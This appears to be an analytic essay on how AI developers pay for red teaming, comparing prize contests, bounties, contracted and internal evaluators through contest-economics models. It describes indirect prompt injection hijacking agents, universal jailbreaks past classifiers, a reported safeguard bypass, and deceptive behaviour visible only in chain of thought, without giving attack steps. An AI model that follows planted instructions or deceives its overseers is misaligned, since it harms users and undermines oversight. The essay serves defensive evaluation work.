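# When prize contests find AI failures better than hired red teams do

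## Three ways to pay for finding failures in an AI model

Companies train large AI models to refuse certain requests and to stay within limits when acting on a user's behalf, but the training is imperfect. A model may give dangerous technical information to someone who words the request unusually, and an AI agent (a model that can take actions such as browsing the web and running programs) may follow instructions that a stranger has planted on a web page. Developers want to find these faults before anyone exploits them, so they pay people to attack their models, a practice called red teaming.

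A developer can offer prizes to outsiders who find failures in its model, pay a chosen group of outsiders for their time, or use its own staff and computers to search. Developers were using all three methods in late 2026. In October, the startup Gray Swan opened a contest with $300,000 in prizes, funded by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The same month, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*).

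Testers find common faults under almost any arrangement. Rare, serious failures are harder to find. A competent tester will probably miss them in a day's work, and they could do great harm if an attacker found them first. Whether a prize contest is more likely than a hired or internal team to find one for the same money depends on who searches, what they can see, and what the sponsor counts as success.

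### Failures, jailbreaks and success rates

A failure mode is a distinct kind of unwanted behavior, and an instance is one occurrence of it. In indirect prompt injection, the subject of Gray Swan's October contest, an attacker tries to hijack an agent by hiding instructions in material it will come across during a task, such as a forum post. The agent's tendency to follow hidden instructions is the failure mode, and each text that works is an instance. A tester who submits forty working texts may have shown the developer only one failure mode, so a sponsor who pays by the instance could pay forty times for the same information.

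A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Those safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor the exchange and block the model's response when they detect a potentially harmful request or answer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests that are probably harmless but that the developer blocks as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them with a single method. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, because an attacker who needs help with many steps of a harmful project can use the same method at each one.

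Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. Anthropic reported that the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, trained on synthetic examples generated from written rules, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Such a figure measures how well a defense holds up against one particular set of attacks. The remaining 4.4% could come from one weakness or from fifty, and a universal jailbreak known to a single careful attacker would barely change the rate.

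### Who searches, and who pays when nothing turns up

Prizes can be contests or bounties, so there are four arrangements to compare. The table lists the usual terms of each, though real programs often depart from them.

| Arrangement | Who may search | What the sponsor pays for | Who bears the cost of an empty search | What the searcher may see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize contest | Usually anyone | High rank, or being first, before a deadline | Mostly the entrants | Usually a version with its safeguards on |
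| Bounty | Anyone, or invited people | Each valid finding | Mostly the searchers | Usually the released product, sometimes an unreleased safeguard |
| Contracted red team | Outsiders whom the sponsor picks | Time | The sponsor | Often early or less guarded versions, under a confidentiality agreement |
| Internal evaluation | The developer's staff and automated systems | Salaries and computing | The developer | Whatever the company lets its staff see |

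The fourth column explains much of the appeal of prizes. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, points out that US government prize competitions shift the risk of failure to the participants and usually pay only for successes, so the sponsor can afford to set an ambitious goal. Entrants who lose usually go unpaid for their work, and people who expect to lose may stay away, which is why economists who model contests spend so much effort on how many people will enter and how hard they will try.

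Gray Swan runs prize contests open to the public on its Arena platform. The top performer on the original version was a lawyer from Melbourne, whom few companies would have thought to hire. Gray Swan's chief executive told Kahn that members of the public attack only models whose safeguards are on. The startup also hosts private arenas for AI companies, sometimes with the safeguards off, and admits only vetted people who have signed confidentiality agreements. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes another public challenge, in February 2025, in which Anthropic invited researchers to find a universal jailbreak for a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

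The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March is an ordinary public bounty, covering abuse and safety risks across the company's products.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the terms on which outside assessors work under contract. OpenAI offers all of them payment, though some decline it, and the payment never depends on the results. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI reviews what they publish. In return, some of them have tested early checkpoints (versions saved before release) and models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI uses "red teaming" only for stress tests of particular safeguards, which it separates from expert assessment of a model's abilities. This distinction makes little difference to incentives, since OpenAI picks both groups in advance.

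METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a chosen tester can see. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model and its raw chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Embedded evaluators go further by working inside the company. Under Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo are to work at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its other embedded assessors.

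Not all of this work is strictly contract work. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, though *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments and accepts only access and model usage from the companies. A search that finds nothing therefore costs METR more than it costs the developer. METR still belongs with the contracted teams for most purposes, because the developer has agreed to the tester beforehand and the tester earns nothing extra for finding a failure.

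Internal evaluators can be given any level of access to the model and can start at once. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams and doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that internal evaluation tends to fall short because developers cannot fully anticipate the outside risks of what they build, and because the pressure to ship on time pushes safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early. Outsiders can help with both problems, although a contractor who hopes for a second contract has an incentive to please the developer.

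In an invitation-only bounty, the sponsor chooses the searchers and shows them something unreleased, as it would with contractors, but pays only for success, as it would in a prize contest. In the summer of 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak against a safeguard it had not yet deployed (*Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*). Anthropic (2025) ran another such program, with rewards of up to $25,000, and explained that it kept it closed so that it could give timely feedback on submissions.

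A program called a bounty can be a contest. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) promised $25,000 to the first person with a true universal jailbreak, with smaller awards for partial wins only at OpenAI's discretion. This made it a contest, because it had a closing date and reserved its main reward for whoever came first. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned it into a continuing private program with a $50,000 reward, still open only to accepted applicants who sign a confidentiality agreement.

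### Failures with a name and failures without one

Finding failures can mean two different jobs. The sponsor may describe a failure beforehand and ask whether anyone can produce an example, or may want to learn about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of.

The first job suits a prize because sponsor and searcher can agree in advance on what counts as winning. For an early bounty on its classifiers, Anthropic gave participants a list of ten forbidden queries and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. In its GPT-5.5 program, OpenAI asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer five biosafety questions from a fresh chat. CSET says prize competitions work best for specific, measurable or solvable challenges.

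A failure that nobody has named has no such test. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty lists known risks, but it also accepts reports of an agent doing something harmful that is not on the list, provided the report shows plausible and material harm. OpenAI may also reward certain other flaws case by case. People who search for these failures risk finding nothing, or finding something that the sponsor declines to pay for, while contractors take neither risk. OpenAI describes its independent lab evaluations as open-ended testing in which the outside team applies its own methods.

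A bounty's wording can also exclude rare behavior by accident. For prompt injections, OpenAI requires that the harmful behavior be reproducible at least half the time. This saves its staff from reviewing many flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works once in a hundred tries. Such an attack would matter a good deal for an agent that encounters it many thousands of times. People call a failure "rare" when it is hard to discover or when it seldom recurs, and a program can be good at catching one kind while ignoring the other.

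Prize contests may also help find failures that nobody has named in advance. Contractors and employees can look without a target, but they are few and tend to have similar training. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that test scenarios can vary in too many ways for any single research team to explore them all. A crowd brings more starting points, but it is unclear whether anyone in it has reason to use them.

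### The arithmetic of many searchers

Let q be the detection probability, the chance that one person who has chosen to search finds a given failure. That person misses it with probability 1 − q. If n people search independently, the chance that all of them miss is (1 − q) multiplied by itself n times, and so

chance of at least one find = 1 − (1 − q)^n.

For an easy failure with q = 0.5, two searchers have a 75% chance of finding it between them, and five have a 97% chance. A sixth adds less than two percentage points. For a hard failure with q = 0.01, one searcher has a 1% chance, ten have just under 10%, a hundred have 63%, and it takes 299 to reach 95%. The simplest argument for a crowd is that a small team will probably find the easy failure but has little chance of finding the hard one, unless its members are much better than average or can see much more.

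Limited access to the model can overturn this result. OpenAI notes that some deceptive behavior may be visible only in a model's chain of thought. For a contestant who sees only final answers, q for that behavior may be zero, in which case the formula gives zero for any n.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, because contestants read the same published jailbreaks and can trade methods. Gray Swan, for example, measures the size of its community by participation in a single Discord channel. Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody can find a certain failure with the methods the crowd tends to use, and a 10% chance that those methods can work, in which case each person finds it with probability 0.1. The average q is still 0.01. But a hundred searchers would have a 10% chance of finding the failure, compared with 63% if they were independent, and a thousand more would add almost nothing.

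Coordination can push the result the other way. If a hundred people each searched a different hundredth of the places where the failure might be, and each was sure to spot it if it was there, together they would always find it. The manager of a hired team can divide the search this way. A contest organizer can try to do the same by setting separate challenges, but entrants search where they think they can win.

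### Four meanings of "outperform"

A sponsor comparing two arrangements might care about the chance per dollar of finding at least one failure. It might care about coverage, the share of existing failure modes that the search finds, weighted by the harm each could do. It might want to find the first failure early. Or it might want a search informative enough that finding nothing would justify releasing the model.

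These measures can rank the same two options differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fixed budget buys either a contest with 100 independent entrants or a team of five experts, and that a model has two failure modes. Failure A is moderately harmful, and each entrant has a 2% chance of finding it. Failure B is ten times as harmful, but entrants cannot find it because it appears only in a version of the model that the public cannot use. Each expert has a 10% chance of finding A and, independently, a 10% chance of finding B. The contest is more likely to find at least one failure (87% against 65% for the team), but the team has higher expected harm-weighted coverage (41% against 8% for the contest).

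The weights are a matter of judgment. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, running from 0 to 4, with each step several times more serious than the last. The score depends on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to obtain. The first criterion makes the weight depend on the date. In Anthropic's illustration, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, because the draft assumes no other tool could find the flaw then. The same behavior scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

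How soon a tester finds a failure matters, as well as how likely they are to find it eventually. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of the model's safeguards, and Anthropic suspended access for all users. Anthropic later judged the bypass minor because weaker models could find the same software flaws. Even so, a report of the bypass a week before launch would have been far more useful to the company than one a week after.

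The value of a null result depends on how much searching was done. When Anthropic wrote on June 30 that nobody had yet discovered a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, the public had had the model for about three days, though expert testers were still working on it. In the invented example, suppose the sponsor initially gives failure A a 50% chance of existing. If all 100 entrants search and find nothing, that probability should drop to about 12%. If the five experts search and find nothing, it should drop only to 37%. But the number of sign-ups is a poor guide to how many contest entrants tried, whereas the sponsor can ask contractors for their hours and notes. If only ten entrants made a serious attempt, the probability should still be 45%. The probability of failure B, which no entrant could have seen, should stay at 50% however many people took part.

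## How prizes and crowd size determine how much searching is done

Economists' models of contests help show when a larger prize or a larger crowd leads to more searching. In these models, people weigh the prize against the time a search would take and the chance that somebody else will win.

### The decision to search

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) studies searches that either succeed or fail, and gives bug bounties as an example. In its model, a sponsor invites n people to look for a single object. Each person knows their own search cost and how costs vary across the population, but not any particular rival's cost. F(c) is the share of people whose cost is c or less. Everyone decides once whether to search. Those who search bear their cost, and each finds the object with probability q. If several people find it, the sponsor picks one of them at random to receive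 the whole prize, V.

A person's chance of winning does not depend on their own cost. If searching is worthwhile for someone, it is therefore worthwhile for everyone with a lower cost, and there must be a cut-off, c*, below which people search and above which they stay out. A randomly chosen invitee searches with probability F(c*), so qF(c*) replaces q in the earlier formula for many searchers:

chance of a find: P = 1 − (1 − qF(c*))^n.

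On average nF(c*) people search. They all have the same chance of the prize, and one of them wins it whenever anybody finds the object. Each searcher therefore wins with probability

Φ(c*) = P ÷ nF(c*).

Someone whose cost is exactly c* must expect to break even, which fixes the cut-off:

c* = VΦ(c*).

Rearranging gives VP = c* × nF(c*). The sponsor's expected payout is the same as if it paid every searcher the cut-off cost, and searchers with lower costs keep the difference.

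A larger prize raises the cut-off, so more people search, while a larger crowd lowers it because each person has more rivals. Inviting more people can therefore reduce the chance that anyone finds the object, as it does in two of the paper's examples. In both, q is 1, so anyone who searches will find the object. The prize is 1 in the first example, and most people's costs are close to 1. In the second, the prize is 1.999 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

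| People invited | Cut-off, costs mostly high | Chance of a find | Cut-off, costs spread evenly | Chance of a find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9151 | 31.06% | 0.9998 | 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.8951 | 29.24% | 0.8136 | 99.35% |
| 4 | 0.8828 | 29.17% | 0.7042 | 99.23% |
| 6 | 0.8669 | 29.89% | 0.5755 | 99.41% |

When most people's search costs are high, a small drop in the cost cut-off excludes many of them. Inviting four people instead of two lowers each person's probability of searching from about 17% to 8%, so the expected number of searchers falls slightly, from 0.34 to 0.33.

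These losses are small, and they depend on the object being easy to find. Gersbach and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on costs, inviting more people always raises the chance of a find if q is low enough. For the mostly high costs in the table, any q below 1/21 is low enough. Inviting too many people is therefore a small concern for a sponsor looking for a rare failure, compared with the risk that none of them will search.

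### Why an unlimited crowd can still fail

Now suppose q is 0.5 and the prize is 1. The table compares two populations, one with costs spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the other from 0.25 to 1.25. The chances of a find come from the paper, and the expected numbers of searchers follow from the payout formula.

| People invited | Searchers, lowest cost 0 | Chance of a find | Searchers, lowest cost 0.25 | Chance of a find |
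|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 77.7% | 1.3 | 48.4% |
| 100 | 10.0 | 99.4% | 2.7 | 74.0% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 99.99% | 3.1 | 79.0% |
| No limit | No limit | Approaches 100% | 3.2 | Approaches 79.7% |

If the lowest cost of searching for anyone is 0.25, nobody will search for expected winnings below that. The searchers' combined expected winnings cannot exceed the prize of 1, so on average at most four people will search, however many the sponsor invites. The actual limit on this average is 3.19. Because people decide separately, the number who search varies by chance, and about 4% of the time nobody searches. The chance that nobody finds the object is e^(−0.5 × 3.19), or about 20%.

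This ceiling disappears if the lowest cost of searching is zero, because a larger crowd then contains more people with costs close to zero, who will search even for a tiny chance of the prize. It also disappears if a fixed share of people enjoy searching enough to do it for nothing, since their number grows with the crowd. Gersbach and colleagues show that when the lowest cost is zero, the sponsor's best prize shrinks toward nothing as the crowd grows. For an AI developer, a few hundred people who like breaking models may be worth more than a much larger crowd that expects payment for its time.

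### Spending the same money on hiring

With a lowest cost of 0.25 and no limit on the crowd, the sponsor pays the prize of 1 whenever somebody finds the object, so the chance of success and the expected payout are both 0.797. If the sponsor could instead hire three people at 0.25 each, they would find the object with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, for a total of 0.75. The hired team does better with slightly fewer searchers than the crowd has on average because exactly three people search every time, while the number searching in the crowd varies and is sometimes seven and sometimes zero.

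But the sponsor has to know whom to hire. The average cost of searching in this population is 0.75. If the sponsor cannot tell who has low costs and has to cover the average cost, its 0.75 pays for one searcher, who has a 0.5 chance of finding a failure. A prize avoids this problem because people with high costs choose not to enter.

Competitive bidding can also reveal costs. The sponsor could ask 100 people for bids, hire the two lowest bidders, and pay each of them the third-lowest bid. Nobody would gain by overstating their cost, because a winner's own bid does not set their pay. The sponsor would pay the two about 0.28 each on average, or 0.56 in total, for a 75% chance of a find. A contest among the same 100 people gives a 74% chance for 0.74.

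This solution works only if the winning bidders do the work. Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, argues that research contracts are often infeasible because the sponsor cannot observe effort and a court cannot verify results. Someone who plans to do nothing can afford to submit the lowest bid and would still be paid, unlike a contestant who skips the search. In the example with three hired searchers, if each skips the search somewhat more than one time in six, their chance of success falls below the crowd's. An AI developer can monitor contractors better than many research sponsors can because it can log every prompt they send, though the amount of work is easier to judge from the logs than the thought behind it.

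Hiring an expert may weaken a prize contest. Gersbach and colleagues add an expert to the crowd who always searches, at the sponsor's expense, and can also win the prize. The others become less willing to search because they face a stronger rival. When the sponsor invites two people with mostly high costs, as in the first row of the first table, adding an expert with an 11% chance of finding the object lowers the overall chance of finding it from 31.1% to 29.2%. When the search is hard, the expert only slightly reduces anyone else's chance of winning, so the sponsor can mostly ignore this effect.

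### What a rare failure would have to pay

A person who cares only about expected earnings will search if the prize multiplied by their chance of winning exceeds their cost. Suppose a serious attempt takes $5,000 worth of time and has a 1% chance of finding a particular failure if it exists. The prize has to be above $500,000 even if there are no rivals. If the searcher thinks there is only a 50% chance that the failure exists, the prize has to be above $1 million.

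A prize of $1 million for a failure that does exist would work about as well as the prize in the earlier example. If search costs range evenly from $5,000 to $25,000, an unlimited crowd again has a 79.7% chance of finding the failure, because the lowest cost is still half of what a lone searcher would expect to win. On average, 159 people search, and the expected payout is about $797,000. In a crowd of 1,000, only about 86 people would search, and their chance of success would be 58%, well below that of an unlimited crowd.

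Hiring loses the advantage it had when q was 0.5. For $795,000, a sponsor could hire 159 people at $5,000 each, who would have an 80% chance of finding the failure, practically the same as the crowd. With that many searchers, variation in the crowd's size hardly matters. At the average cost of $15,000, the sponsor could hire only 53 people, who would have a 41% chance. For rare failures, the choice depends mainly on whether the sponsor can find people who are cheap for their ability and get them to work, assuming that both groups can see the same things and search independently.

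Rewards for finding AI failures are far below $500,000. Google raised its software bug rewards in 2024, and OpenAI has doubled its biosafety reward to $50,000. The extra $25,000 is worth $250 to someone with a 1% chance of success. A $50,000 reward justifies $5,000 of time only for people who think they have at least a 10% chance.

Rewards of this size can make sense if one search might turn up many different failures. Gersbach and colleagues extend their model to add up a searcher's expected winnings over several kinds of object. If the same $5,000 of work gave a 1% chance of finding each of twenty failures, a reward of $25,000 per failure would let a searcher without rivals break even. A sponsor that pays for many kinds of failure therefore gives people more reason to search than one that names a single target, although it may not learn about the failure it fears most.

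Most people also dislike risk, which makes a long shot less attractive than its expected value suggests. Economists often model this by assuming that satisfaction rises by the same amount each time wealth doubles. Under this assumption, someone with $100,000 would give up $5,000 for a 1% chance at a prize only if the prize were at least about $16 million. Someone with $1 million would need about $650,000. The figures rest on that simple assumption, but they help explain why a person who depends on their earnings might prefer a modest contract to a famous prize. A company that employs many searchers could spread the risk and enter for a smaller prize.

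Reputation and enjoyment, by contrast, make people more willing to enter. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, studied TopCoder, a platform on which programmers compete to write software. Only about a third of its algorithm contests offered cash, and its executives told the researchers that they saw little difference in performance between contests with and without it. Members cared about their public ratings, which could also help them get jobs at companies such as Google and Microsoft. In the entry condition, these benefits reduce the cost of searching. If a search costs $5,000 and a person values the fun and reputation at $4,700, the net cost is $300, so a 1% chance at $50,000, worth $500 on average, is enough to make entering worthwhile.

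TopCoder's algorithm contests lasted only 75 minutes, and people may be willing to give up an evening without pay but not a month. Confidentiality also makes it harder to build a reputation, so people in OpenAI's private biosafety program may have less to show for their work than TopCoder members with public ratings.

### How hard contestants try as the field grows

People who enter a contest also decide how long to keep going. Taylor modeled a research tournament in which the contestant who finds the innovation the sponsor values most wins. He concluded that unrestricted entry was a mistake, because each contestant puts in less effort as the field grows. This kind of model fits AI contests that rank entries by severity or number of successful attacks better than it fits a reward for one specified jailbreak.

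*Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyzes a similar contest. Each of N players makes attempts of varying quality at a cost of c per attempt, without seeing the other players' attempts, and the best submission wins a prize W. With no limit on attempts, each player keeps going until an attempt reaches a quality threshold λ. F is now the distribution of attempt quality, so 1 − F(λ) is the chance that a single attempt is good enough to submit.

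A submission exactly at the threshold would lose, because every rival submits something better. Having reached that point is therefore worth nothing, and competition drives the expected profit from continuing to zero as well. One more attempt clears the threshold with probability 1 − F(λ), and a submission that clears it wins with probability 1/N on average. Setting the expected gain from an attempt equal to its cost gives (1 − F(λ))W/N = c, or

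1 − F(λ) = Nc/W.

Suppose the prize is $50,000 and each attempt costs $100. With two contestants, each keeps trying until an attempt is in the top 0.4%, which takes 250 attempts on average. With a hundred contestants, each stops at an attempt in the top 20%, which takes five on average. Adding contestants doesn't change the average total of 500 attempts, because together they spend the full value of the prize on searching.

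With the total fixed, a small field is slightly more likely to find something exceptional. If only one attempt in a thousand reveals a very serious failure, the chance that somebody submits such a failure is 44% with two contestants and 39% with a hundred. People in a large field stop sooner, and by chance the best attempts sometimes come from people who would have won anyway. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that two contestants are best for a sponsor that sets the prize optimally and allows unlimited attempts.

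Earlier, Fullerton and McAfee (1999) and Che and Gale (2003) also argued that restricting a research contest to two firms can be optimal. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, summarize the reasoning: two equally able contestants are enough to create competition, and each still has a 50% chance of winning. Fullerton and McAfee also pointed out that a small field costs less to run and judge, which matters to a developer whose staff have to read every submission.

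But a deadline can change the effect of entry. If each player has time for only a few attempts, competition cannot eliminate all their expected profit. An additional rival still lowers everyone's chance of winning, but also makes a mediocre submission less likely to win, which gives players a reason to keep searching for a better one. Ozdenoren and Erkurt found that Taylor had left this second effect out of a derivative, which led him to claim that the threshold at which players stop searching always falls as the field grows. By their account, Brookins, Usvitskiy and Taylor independently identified the same omission in 2026.

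Under the corrected formula, the threshold for stopping rises and then falls as the number of contestants grows, so a moderately larger field makes each person search harder, but a very large one discourages them. Suppose each contestant can make up to two attempts and submit the better one, and the prize is worth a hundred times the cost of an attempt. With two contestants, a player stops after the first attempt only if it is in the top 10%. With ten, it has to be in the top 4%. With fifty, the threshold is still about the top 5%, but with seventy-five it drops to roughly the top two-thirds.

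The deadline also weakens the case for having only two contestants. Ozdenoren and Erkurt find that sponsors do better with more contestants when attempts are limited and a few results are far more valuable than the rest. AI failures plausibly fit this pattern, because one universal jailbreak may do more harm than hundreds of narrow ones. The deadline limits people who write prompts by hand more than those who use automated systems, so contests among automated attackers may be closer to the case where attempts are unlimited.

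How a sponsor divides the prize money can also matter. Gersbach and colleagues find that, for a fixed total, a single prize gives the best chance of a find. In the unlimited version of Ozdenoren and Erkurt's contest, splitting the money among the higher ranks makes no difference, but paying whoever comes last reduces searching because that person is paid just for taking part.

### When a larger field is worth the lost effort

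Terwiesch and Xu questioned the earlier preference for small fields of contestants because a sponsor usually wants one excellent answer and does not mind getting many bad ones. They distinguish problems that depend mainly on expertise, problems that depend on the sponsor's taste, and problems that require trial and error. In their model of trial-and-error problems, each of n contestants chooses in advance how many experiments to run. As the field grows, each contestant runs fewer, but the total rises in proportion to (n − 1)/n. Two contestants together run half as many experiments as an unlimited field would, and ten run 90% as many.

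In Terwiesch and Xu's model, two contestants together spend half the value of the prize on their work and keep the rest as profit, so adding contestants can increase the total work done. In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's model, two contestants already spend the prize's full value, so adding more does not increase the total. Much of the disagreement about how many contestants to have comes from whether models assume that contestants commit to an amount of work or keep going until they have something good enough. People who set aside a weekend for a red-teaming contest are closer to committing to an amount of work.

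Terwiesch and Xu also compare contests with work inside the firm. If a problem needs only trial and error, a contest beats internal work only when outsiders can run experiments more cheaply, because the firm can run the same experiments itself. A contest is more useful when some outsider may have far more expertise than the firm's staff. Testing thousands of variations on a known attack is close to pure trial and error, and a developer can run its own model at cost. The developer has more reason to hold a contest if it suspects that someone outside knows a kind of attack its staff do not.

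Boudreau and colleagues tested these ideas with data from TopCoder, which divided contestants into rooms of up to 20. The data suited the test because people in different rooms worked on the same problems, and the number of direct rivals varied partly because some people signed up and did not appear. Across 9,661 room contests on 645 problems, each additional rival lowered the average score by about five points, or a little under 2% of the mean. The best score in a room fell less than the other scores. On problems that drew on several fields of knowledge, where the right approach was less obvious, adding competitors raised the best score.

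This is good evidence that both effects exist and that larger fields are more useful on uncertain problems. It is weaker evidence about open contests on AI models. Because 99% of the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, it doesn't show what happens when a field grows from five people to five thousand. The programmers also had a clear test of success and could see when rivals submitted solutions, which may not be true of people searching for an unnamed failure.

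Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, followed 2,775 contestants in 755 software contests and found that most did worse as rivals joined, while the most skilled did better. This is encouraging for a sponsor if the most skilled contestants are also the most likely to find a rare failure, but a high rating on familiar problems may not predict well who will find an unfamiliar one. Korpeoglu (2015) suggests that effort might rise because a larger field has a stronger expected runner-up, so the winner has to do more to finish ahead. He concludes that open entry is optimal more often than earlier theory suggested.

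*On the Role of Group Size in Tournaments* theorizes that each contestant's effort rises with the number of contestants when good results are likely and falls when they are unlikely. Rare AI failures seem to fit the unlikely case, so a sponsor might get less effort from each person in a large crowd. The sponsor might still gain from the number of different approaches, provided that people do not all look in the same places.

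### Prizes against research contracts

In *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), the economist Brian Wright compared patents, prizes and research contracts when researchers know things that the sponsor does not. With a contract, the sponsor can set the amount of research directly but has to judge the costs and prospects itself. A prize makes use of what researchers know but may attract too many of them, because each one ignores how their entry lowers the others' chances of winning.

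The $1 million prize for a rare failure illustrates this problem. Each of the 159 searchers has about a 0.5% chance of winning, but only a 0.2% chance of finding the failure when nobody else does. The other 0.3% comes at the expense of rivals and adds nothing to the sponsor's chance of success. The sponsor can limit the waste by offering less than the discovery is worth. For an unlimited crowd, Gersbach and colleagues derive the best prize as

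V = Wc × ln(Wq/c) ÷ (Wq − c),

where W is now the value of the discovery to the sponsor and c is the lowest cost of searching. If finding the failure would prevent $100 million of harm, q is 1% and c is $5,000, the best prize is about $2.7 million. It attracts around 530 searchers, who almost certainly find the failure. Hiring 530 people at $5,000 each would cost about the same and work equally well.

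The two methods differ when the sponsor misjudges the difficulty. Suppose each searcher really has a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, and potential entrants know it. The $2.7 million prize is worth less than $3,000 to each of them, so nobody spends $5,000 on a search. The sponsor keeps its money but learns nothing about the model. The 530 contractors would still have a 41% chance of finding the failure, which would be well worth their cost when $100 million is at stake.

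A prize works better than hiring when the sponsor has overlooked people with an unusual advantage. Someone who already has a method with a 20% chance of working would spend $5,000 worth of time pursuing a $50,000 prize if they expected few rivals. The sponsor would have to find this person to hire them, but a prize can attract them without the sponsor knowing who they are.

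## How contestants choose where to look and what risks to take

Models of contest entry and effort usually assume that everyone looks for the same thing in the same way. But people who attack an AI model also choose which failure to look for and which method to use. A contestant can spend a week on variations of a jailbreak that already works on other models, or on an idea that will probably lead nowhere. Prize rules affect that choice, so a contest can attract many contestants and still miss a rare failure because nobody had a reason to look for it.

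### Why paying only for the best result favors long shots

Suppose a contest scores every entry for severity. A familiar method produces a score between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely, and an unfamiliar method produces a score between 3 and 6. Both average 4.5. Dasgupta and Maskin use these two ranges in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) to explain why competing researchers take risks.

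If ten contestants all use the familiar method, each has a 10% chance of winning. A contestant who switches to the unfamiliar method has a one-third chance of scoring above 5, which beats everybody, and a one-third chance of scoring between 4 and 5, which wins one time in ten. Switching raises the chance of winning to about 37%. The one-third chance of scoring below 4 does little harm, because last place pays the same as second.

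The advantage of the riskier method disappears if enough people win. With a single rival, the chance of winning is 50% whichever method the contestant uses. If nine of ten contestants won a prize, switching to the riskier method would raise the chance of missing out from 10% to 37%. *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) finds the same threshold of one half in a more general model. When fewer than half of the contestants win, each does better with a riskier method, and with one whose results differ from everyone else's. A safer method with results similar to everyone else's is better when more than half win. People seem to respond to this in practice. In an experiment reported in *Risk-taking in tournaments* (Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann, 2016), participants took more risk when a smaller proportion of them could win.

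A sponsor that wants to see one severe failure should welcome this kind of risk. If all ten contestants switch to the unfamiliar method, each again has a 10% chance of winning, but the average best score rises from 4.9 to 5.7.

The sponsor's and the contestant's interests diverge when the risky method costs more. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, two firms compete for a prize equal to the quality of the winner's result. If one firm switches from a method with a narrow range of possible results to one with a wide range, its expected winnings rise by 0.28, but the expected quality of the better result rises by only 0.22. The other 0.06 comes out of its rival's expected winnings. If switching costs 0.25, the firm will switch even though the gain in quality is worth less than the cost.

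Dasgupta and Maskin prove that competition produces too much risk in this sense if high scores are not much rarer than moderate ones (specifically, if the density of results falls more slowly than 1/x as the score x rises). AI failures may well violate this condition, since mild failures are probably far more common than catastrophic ones. In that case, the theorem doesn't settle whether competition produces too much risk. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise found that the gap between the risks firms choose and the risks society would prefer depends on how skewed the possible results are.

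Contestants can also take risks instead of working harder. Hvide (2000), in *Tournament rewards and risk taking*, modeled contestants who choose both their effort and the spread of their results, and found that under ordinary tournament rewards they take large risks and make little effort. Extra work rarely changes who wins when luck decides most of the outcome. Hvide's remedy is to give the prize to the most moderate result, which would be useless to a sponsor looking for extreme ones. Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025), in *Choosing Your Own Luck*, show that when contestants control their own risk, giving the entire budget to the top performer maximizes expected effort under a wide variety of cost functions. A single large prize may therefore produce less effort than the sponsor hoped for, but dividing the money would often produce even less.

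Contestants may gamble even when the odds are against them. In Seel and Strack's *Gambling in Contests* (2012), each player privately watches a balance that moves up and down at random and decides when to stop, and the highest balance wins. Suppose every balance starts at 100 and everyone else stops immediately. A player who keeps betting 1 at a time, with only a 49% chance of winning each bet, still has a 96% chance of reaching 101 before going broke, and 101 is enough to win. Every player has this incentive, so no player is certain to stop at the start. Seel and Strack find that players lose most when the bets are only slightly unfavorable, because they keep betting for longer when the odds are better. A contestant who has found a narrow jailbreak may similarly have to choose between submitting it now and trying to develop it into a more severe one before a rival reports it.

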